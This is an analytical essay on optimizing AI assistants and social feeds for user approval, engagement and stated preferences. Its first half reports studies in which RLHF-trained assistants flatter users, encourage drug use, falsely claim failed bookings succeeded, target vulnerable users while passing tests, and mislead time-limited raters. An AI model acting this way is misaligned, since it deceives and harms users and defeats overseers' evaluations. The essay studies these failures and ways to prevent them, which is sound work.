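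Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

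The user test was a weak check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, and the developers had just trained the model to get more thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would probably do well on it.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

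The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

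### What simulated users taught an assistant

Five months before the withdrawal, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant is trained mainly to earn a thumbs-up from users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant on the answers that had earned a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

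The simulated users asked for four kinds of help:

| Situation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drug use | Encourage it |
| A user asks it to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
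| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers designed the simulated users. In the smoking example, users who tried the harmful thing had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They also accept that most real people who confide in an assistant may not reward it for encouraging drug use.

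They therefore ran another version of the drug-use conversations in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize those users from how they described themselves, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This makes the problem hard to find, because someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between this assistant and the original model.

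An assistant trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is more likely to learn tricks that work on particular kinds of people than one trained on paid annotators' choices. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversations they rate. An annotator usually rates somebody else's conversation, so the assistant has no information about the annotator and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

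### When the rater can't check the answer

In the failed booking, users could not see what the assistant did. More often, people can see the whole answer but lack the time or knowledge to judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each program. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

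The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because the students also relied on simple tests.

| Task | Rise in people's approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before training | After training |
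|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate. They had learned to invent convincing statistics and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests a person was likely to try.

Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. It cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of examples the model had too little text to work out the answer. The reward model saw no passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna et al. supplied the full text and used a newer model, training with the general reward raised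 accuracy from 49% to 72%.

The critics found that the code had also cut about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human tests. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because people in a hurry don't read long sources either. That fairly describes many raters, but most developers would at least give the model the passage it has to answer questions about.

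The critique undermines the claim that standard training would have produced the wrong answers, but not the finding that people approved more of them after training. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that a model learns to be persuasive when neither it nor the reward can distinguish true answers from false ones. The critics accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and regard training on users' feedback as a case where this has already happened. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.

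### When people prefer to hear that they are right

Even people who have all the facts may rate an answer higher when it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often the answers of 11 AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer of every post was in the wrong, but the models' answers took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. According to their 2025 preprint, the researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 and included GPT-5, so the problem continued after the GPT-4o withdrawal.

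They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own life and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the assistant to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Compared with people who got the disapproving version, those who got the flattering one

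- rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the assistant again;
- felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale;
- were 10% less willing to apologize, put things right or change their behaviour.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. After a flattering reply, they were 28% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

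These experiments had no neutral assistant, so some of the effect may come from the disapproving version making people feel guilty. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some of the people who became more sure of themselves may have been right. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined dilemmas, where a crowd of strangers had already judged the writer to be at fault.

The gap in ratings is small considering that one assistant defended people and the other condemned them. But RLHF can turn a small gap into a large change in behaviour. The gap is also hard to correct because, as the experiments show, the answer had already changed people's view of the quarrel by the time they rated it, and they judged it by that new view.

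### Ratings from real conversations

The most direct evidence on real users comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

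The researchers also examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated. Exchanges with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. These exchanges became more common during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

In a small number of conversations, the harm had visibly happened. Some people sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, then came back to say it "wasn't me". These exchanges got lower ratings than average. Others accepted a conspiracy theory that the assistant confirmed, and some of them ended relationships or moved house because of it. Most still believed the theory, and their exchanges got higher ratings than average.

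### Would a better question help?

A developer could ask users whether an answer was honest or fair instead of whether they liked it. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this would not help much, because people can't report flattery they don't notice, however the question is worded. Their trust scale included questions about whether the assistant was truthful and genuine, and the flattering version scored higher on it. Participants were also about as likely to call the flattering assistant objective as the disapproving one.

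*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes a more radical change, in which developers collect judgements about what an answer must not do instead of asking "which response is better?" It argues that answers to that question inevitably mix quality with agreement. A rule against inventing a source is easier to apply consistently than a general idea of quality. But a rater still has to notice the invented source, and flattery often contains no single sentence that breaks a rule.

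Developers can also keep asking users the same question and correct the reward instead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives an adjustment that cancels the amplification in its idealized setting, though its authors have not tested it in training. They cite 2024 work in which a penalty for signs of sycophancy reduced sycophancy.

### Rating the advice after seeing how it turned out

If people give misleading answers high ratings because they expect things to go well, a developer can wait to ask them until they know the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. They trained one version on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. They trained another on ratings that the customer gave after learning what happened next, such as whether the television they bought had the 8K screen they wanted. A language model simulated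 this outcome, which didn't depend on what the assistant had promised, so a false promise no longer earned a better rating.

Then 200 real people tried one version or the other and rated it twice on a five-point scale. Between the two ratings, those who had bought something learned whether it met their needs:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
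| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, but their delayed ratings clearly differed. Delay works here, as it would for a recipe video, because people later find out what they can't check at the time. Shopping suits delayed ratings unusually well because it is clear whether a television has the right screen. The researchers also used small models and told every buyer how the purchase had turned out, whereas many real users never learn how good the advice they received was.

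The Anthropic data show the same limit. People who regretted a message had discovered the mistake, and their ratings reflected it, but people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory would probably still praise the assistant a month later. Delaying the rating also doesn't correct it when the assistant has wrongly convinced someone that they owed no apology.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has this weakness too, and much depends on how the company measures that satisfaction. If OpenAI counts how often people return, it may reward the same flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to come back to the assistant that took their side.

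### Expert raters and written principles

Experts can catch errors that ordinary users miss, but they need time and the source material. Wen and colleagues' readers were skilled and well paid, yet with three minutes per answer they misjudged more than 40% of answers even before the model was trained with RLHF. The correct answers came from small groups of people who had read the same passages without a time limit. Experts are also less open to flattery, because they have no stake in the user's disputes. At OpenAI, they sensed a problem that the user test had missed, but the company overruled them. However, experts can't hear the other side of a user's story, and there are too few of them to rate more than a small sample.

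Developers increasingly write down how an assistant should behave and have other AI systems judge its answers against these principles. This addresses the preference for flattery most directly, because the answers don't have to please the judge. But the principles only help if they affect training or the decision to launch. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but no launch test checked for it. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering of two responses.

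Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, at one point making up 75% of it. The assistant did better on safety tests but still encouraged harmful behaviour in the drug-use conversations. Second, they had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version using a set of written principles. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling, which the second model was less likely to flag as harmful.

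They recommend that developers run general tests and also inspect suspicious answers from the conversations used in training. An assistant that misbehaves only with certain users will pass any test that doesn't include those users, and outside evaluators seldom have access to the training conversations.

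## Do stated preferences make a better target than engagement?

An AI assistant trained on approval can learn to flatter people, but training it on how long they keep chatting would create other problems. Platforms face the same choice when ranking feeds. Without surveys, they usually rank by clicks and watch time, so they have to weigh the errors in survey answers against the errors in those measures.

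### What behaviour has in its favour

Economists tend to trust choices more than statements because people who keep choosing ten-minute cooking videos give up other things they could have watched or done, while tapping "worth my time" on a survey takes almost no effort. Behavioural data also covers every user, including the 98% or so who ignore surveys.

Even advocates of asking users accept much of this. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, agree that behavioural data are far more plentiful than ratings and very good at predicting what people will do next. They quote Xavier Amatriain, formerly of Netflix, as saying that such data "almost always" work better than explicit ratings.

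People also use feeds more when platforms rank them by predicted behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues collected results from experiments in which some users got a feed ordered mainly by time of posting:

| Platform | Change in use with a roughly chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 3% less time after 10 days, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time on average over three months |
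| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time on average over three months |
| Twitter, group kept on the old feed from 2016 | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day |

These are large effects, and Twitter's lasted for years. If ranking by predicted behaviour mostly showed people things they disliked, one might expect them to gradually leave. But the usual feeds in these experiments also used quality scores and other adjustments, so the effects can't all be attributed to engagement predictions. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased views of untrustworthy sources by 70%, probably in part because it lacked those adjustments. The experiments show that ranking by predicted behaviour keeps people on a platform better than ranking by time does, but none of them compared engagement with survey answers.

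### What an answer can add

Suppose someone says they want fewer political arguments in their feed but opens every one they see. Clicks alone can't distinguish between the two explanations Ekstrand and Willemsen offer. The person may not understand their own taste, in which case the platform should go by the clicks. Or they may be unhappy with the habit, in which case recommendations based on their clicks will reinforce it.

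In a 2014 talk that Ekstrand and Willemsen describe, Neil Hunt of Netflix said that the company's main measure, the number of films people watch, can't distinguish someone who gets value from the service from someone who is addicted to it. People may also watch something only because the platform offered nothing better.

Survey answers can also explain why someone engaged with a post, which engagement alone doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony. That person may be interested in the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and a platform that guesses wrong will fill their feed with posts that don't interest them. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

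People sometimes engage less because they got what they wanted. For example, a person who finds the answer at the top of a page of search results has no reason to click. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test of a new ranking in which clicks rose while the predicted number of successful searches without a click fell. In another test, a click measure got worse while predicted successes improved. The successes were a model's estimates, so the tests don't prove which measure was right, but a team that counted only clicks would not have seen the conflict between the two.

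Survey answers are not a safe target by themselves. An answer may describe an aspiration that the person never acts on, and people often can't judge whether a video was accurate. Ekstrand and Willemsen want users' stated wishes to be a "third leg" of the design process, alongside behavioural data and designers' judgement.

### How more use can mean less value

The objection to engagement applies even to a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider such a platform, which can observe only how long users stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

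Their model treats a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one thoughtful. After each video, the impulsive side automatically starts another with probability p, which the paper calls the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to go on. The thoughtful side stays interested after each video with probability q. Each video is worth v on average until it loses interest, and nothing after that. Every video also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

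A visit therefore has two parts. First the person watches what they came for, which takes 1 ÷ (1 − q) videos on average. Then they keep watching until the impulsive side lets go, which takes another p ÷ (1 − p). Adding the two parts gives

average videos per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

average net value per visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

Moreishness makes visits longer and lowers their value. The table shows what happens when v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that the person wants to watch five videos on average:

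| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 24 videos and have a net value of −9, so the thoughtful side decides not to open the app. A platform that tracked only visit length would see its metric rise steadily until it lost the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, visits are longest at the point where their net value falls to zero.

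Better videos can produce the same increase in viewing. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, visits also grow from five videos to nine, but their net value rises from 10 to 18. The platform can't determine from viewing data alone whether nine videos are worth 18 or 6 to the user.

Engagement can also mislead when people stay longer because it takes them longer to get what they came for, as when a repair channel spreads five minutes of instructions over ten episodes. But maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing value if none of the content is very moreish and the items are about equally valuable. So engagement could be a good target for a company's library of lectures but a bad one for the same company's feed of short clips.

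In the model, retention is also limited evidence of a feed's quality. At a moreishness of 0.9, the person keeps coming back even though a visit is worth only a tenth of what it could be. Their return shows only that the feed is slightly better than nothing, not that it is close to the best one the platform could offer.

This is a theory rather than a measurement. It assumes that the wishes of a person's thoughtful side are the real ones, and that people can estimate what a visit will be worth before they open the app. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is a fine way to spend time could reject the first assumption.

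### Using surveys to check engagement

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide, instead of ranking by the answers. A platform could ask people how much they want to watch and compare that with how much they do watch. In the example, someone who wants five videos and watches nine has watched four too many, so p ÷ (1 − p) is 4 and p is 0.8. The estimate would be rough, because people are bad at reporting how long they spend online. Unwanted viewing would also be a poor thing to minimize, because it falls to zero when people leave the platform.

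A platform could also check whether people are more satisfied after longer visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming.

But a steady rise doesn't prove that moreishness is harmless. When p and q are both 0.8 in the example, the model's formula for the average value of a visit lasting t videos simplifies to 1.5 + 0.5t. Longer visits are better on average because people often stay longer when they find a lot to enjoy. Yet moreishness reduces the average value of a visit from 10 to 6.

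An experiment is a clearer test than comparing visits. If a change lengthens visits but lowers satisfaction, the extra time is probably unwanted. A few thousand survey answers can be enough for this, although detecting small changes in satisfaction would take far more.

### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

The most direct comparison of an engagement-ranked feed with what its users say they want comes from a study of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted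 to see tweets like each one.

Participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets overall, but 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. Answers were scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". If their standard deviation was about 0.8, the overall gain is equivalent to 5 tweets in 100 moving from "indifferent" to "yes", and the political loss to about 14 in 100 moving one step down.

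Twitter's own experiments found that ranking by engagement greatly increased the time people spent on the site. But it improved their stated satisfaction only slightly, and it lowered their satisfaction with political content.

The political tweets that the algorithm chose were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the tweets it chose were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets. This may be why users didn't want more of the political tweets, though the study didn't test whether removing the anger would have raised users' ratings.

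The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They kept the ten tweets that the person had rated highest out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed was less partisan than Twitter's choices and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness.

But most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The tweets in the new feed were less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards the other side. People seem to have asked to see fewer insults against their own side, but not fewer against the other. The new feed also didn't differ significantly from Twitter's in how people felt about either side after reading it.

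The researchers also changed how the ranking broke ties, putting the less hostile of two equally rated tweets first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side. With only three possible answers, ties are common, so the rule for breaking them can matter a good deal. The rule also rests on a judgement about what people should see, which didn't come from the survey.

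The third feed was a simulation limited to a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked. A platform with millions of tweets might find polite ones from the other side that people would be glad to read. The researchers also ranked the tweets using people's real answers about every one, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of those answers and would get weaker results.

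The participants came from an online site for paid tasks and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They answered a long list of questions about roughly twenty tweets, so some may have stopped paying attention, although the researchers removed people who failed attention checks. The study also captured only one moment, so it doesn't show what people would think after months with a feed built from their answers, or what would happen once people who write tweets adapted to it.

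### A different result on Facebook

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) found that stated preferences were less biased towards people's own group than engagement was. The researchers interviewed 662 American Facebook users by video while the users shared their screens. An interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in each user's feed and the apparent race of each poster. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post by a person rather than a company, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to").

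Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook put those by people of the user's own race 1.2 places higher on average. With 200 users in India, the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims instead and found a gap of 1.1 places.

For a smaller group of Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts that each person had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written

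- 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see;
- 50.5% of the first ten posts that Facebook showed;
- 59.9% of the last ten posts that users had interacted with.

Ranking those feeds by what people said they wanted would therefore have reduced the own-race share near the top by about six percentage points, although, as on Twitter, nobody used a feed ranked this way.

Agan and colleagues think the cause is that people scroll quickly and react without much thought, so prejudices they don't endorse affect what they click. Facebook's algorithm then learns from the clicks. To test this, they had 981 people choose films recommended by strangers, and randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested their race and sex. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. Among people in a hurry, the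 difference was 3.1 points. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant preference whether or not they were in a hurry, so the evidence that haste increases the bias is mixed.

Users may also have given fair-sounding answers because an interviewer was watching. The researchers reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed. They also note that Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias, and argue that embarrassment should have affected answers about those just as much. That second point is weak because the interviewer asked how familiar each suggested friend was, and users had little reason to be embarrassed about that.

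The Twitter and Facebook results can both be right. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own race partly by reflex, but favour their own political side both by reflex and on reflection. If so, asking people what they want will reduce the racial bias but preserve the political one. The posts also differed, since Facebook users were mostly rating posts by friends they had chosen, while a tweet from the other party may well attack the reader's views.

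Stated preferences also depend on the task. When Kim and colleagues had young adults choose news for an invented person, participants prioritized diversity, among other values. People may accept opposing views in principle for somebody else's feed but still reject most posts expressing those views in their own.

### Which target wins over months and years

Early changes in engagement can reverse. The Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality adjustments ended up less active after two years, and YouTube's watch time fell when it demoted tabloid-style videos but later recovered. On Facebook, the biggest effects came from removing penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show ads.

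Such reversals are good evidence against maximizing short-term engagement. They are weaker evidence for optimizing survey answers, because Facebook and YouTube were using quality scores, which are the same for every viewer of an item. Platforms get such scores from paid raters, classifiers and fixed rules, so they can correct for clickbait without surveying ordinary viewers.

Facebook's "worth your time" test used survey answers and cut views of misinformation by 12%. But it lasted only 15 days, and a feed could show less misinformation without leaving people any happier with the time they spend on it.

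According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms had found that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention. Other survey models were not, and the result depended on how the question was worded and how the platform defined retention. In 2024, they knew of no clear public evidence of this. Meta and Kuaishou have since reported very small gains in how often people return, but their tests lasted only two weeks and one week, respectively. No published experiment has kept a large group on a survey-ranked feed for two years.

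Retention is also a biased test of whether stated preferences make a better target than engagement, because retention itself measures behaviour. If a survey-ranked feed helps someone watch the five videos they wanted and then go to bed, their visits get shorter, and they may open the app less often because they no longer do it out of habit. A platform that relied on retention would conclude that the survey-ranked feed had failed.

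These experiments also change viewers' feeds without changing what video makers produce. If a whole platform switched to ranking by survey answers, makers would start competing for good answers, so a test on a few percent of users can't show the full effect of either target.

### Experiments that measured time and experience

A few recent field experiments tracked both what people did and what they said. The largest, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of thousands of Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. Five new rankings promoted things like constructive comments, reliable news, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The analysis covered 9,386 people, including a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same.

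| Outcome, all five rankings together | Change |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Index of self-reported experience on social media | −0.038 standard deviations |

With the new rankings, people spent more time on X and less on Facebook and Reddit. Across the platforms overall, they reported slightly worse experiences. Time was therefore an unreliable sign of whether people thought their experience had improved. The paper's main results don't report experience separately for each platform, so people may not have had a worse experience on X itself.

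Reported experience also got worse while an outcome that many people would call good improved. The ranking that added news reduced hostility between the parties by 0.044 standard deviations, more than any other ranking, but lowered reported experience by 0.068. Stray and colleagues aren't sure why, but they note that news is often upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones that people valued. A platform that ranked only by reported experience would probably have dropped this ranking, and one that ranked only by time on Facebook might have done the same.

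All these effects are small, and the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. The rankings also relied on researchers' ideas of good content, not on each user's answers. The experiment is better evidence that the possible targets differ than that any one is best.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a feed that followed each user's own wishes. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets people write down what they want more or less of. As they scroll, it asks them about borderline videos and suggests new preferences. It then adds and removes videos, and imitates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm. In a ten-day study, a comparison group used a version that waited for users to take the initiative.

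| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Without prompts, people watched the videos they wanted for almost the same time, on average, as the others, so an algorithm that used only watch time would have had trouble identifying the videos they wanted. With prompts, people watched the videos they wanted nearly 50% longer than the others, on average. Watch time may therefore be a better guide to what people want once they have thought about it. But the study had only 15 participants, and people who regularly answer questions about their preferences may be trying to watch what they said they wanted.

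How people state their preferences also affects how much they like the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described the feed they wanted, either in their own words or in an interview with an AI system that asked about details and awkward cases. Of these people, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the other feed, and the rest had no preference.

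Asking people what they want does little to improve a feed unless the system uses their answers to rank posts. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a test lasting several months on a live feed in the United States and Canada, which offered people feedback buttons suited to what they were watching. The buttons raised clicks on the controls by 3.3%, but on their own they didn't significantly improve the quality of the feed. Quality improved only when the system also used the feedback to reorder posts. A company that judged the buttons by clicks on the controls could therefore have considered them successful even without that improvement.

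### Combining two imperfect signals

If behaviour and survey answers both contain errors, a platform can use each to correct the other. How well this works depends on whether the two are wrong about the same videos.

Suppose the true value of videos to a viewer has a variance of 1. The platform has two signals of that value, engagement and a survey score. Each equals the true value plus an error that is unrelated to it and also has a variance of 1. Either signal alone has a correlation of 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71, with the true value.

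Averaging the signals keeps the true value intact and cancels part of the errors. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the variance of the averaged error is (1 + r) ÷ 2, so

correlation of the average with true value = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 + r) ÷ 2)

The last column of the table gives the expected true value of the highest-scoring of 100 videos, in standard deviations above average, if the distributions are bell-shaped.

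| What the platform ranks by | Correlation with true value | True value of the top video |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal alone | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| Average, errors unrelated | 0.82 | 2.05 |
| Average, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| Average, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.73 | 1.82 |

When the two signals' errors have a correlation of 0.8, adding the second signal yields only about a sixth of the improvement it would if the errors were uncorrelated.

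Survey models built on engagement data risk ending up in that last row. For example, people may watch a clip to the end because it promises a surprise that never comes, which makes its engagement score too high. If the survey model has learned that people are usually satisfied with videos they finish, and has no other inputs that identify such clips, it will predict satisfaction here too. The platform then adds together two scores with the same error.

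Adding a noisy signal to engagement can help more than adding an accurate one if the noisy signal's errors are less correlated with engagement's. Suppose the survey score's error has a variance of 4, which lowers its correlation with true value to 0.45, but is unrelated to engagement's error. The best combination puts 80% of the weight on engagement and 20% on the survey, and it correlates with true value at 0.75, compared with 0.73 for two accurate signals whose errors correlate at 0.8. Equal weights would lower the correlation to 0.67, which is worse than using engagement alone. Survey predictions that improve a feed at a small weight can therefore make it worse at a large one.

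A survey model that agrees closely with engagement also isn't necessarily a good one. With an error correlation of 0.8, the two signals in the example have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but each has a correlation of only 0.71 with true value. Two signals with small, unrelated errors could also have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and each would then have a correlation of 0.95 with true value. The platform can't distinguish these cases using only the two signals.

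Agan and colleagues propose training a model directly on the difference between what people say they want and what they click. The platform would survey a small sample, learn which kinds of posts people click more or less often than their answers would suggest, and adjust the engagement scores for similar posts. This uses the survey only for what engagement data can't provide, but it treats the survey answer as correct wherever the two disagree. That would have reduced a bias in the Facebook posts that users apparently didn't want, but for the political tweets, it might also have removed more of the other side's views.
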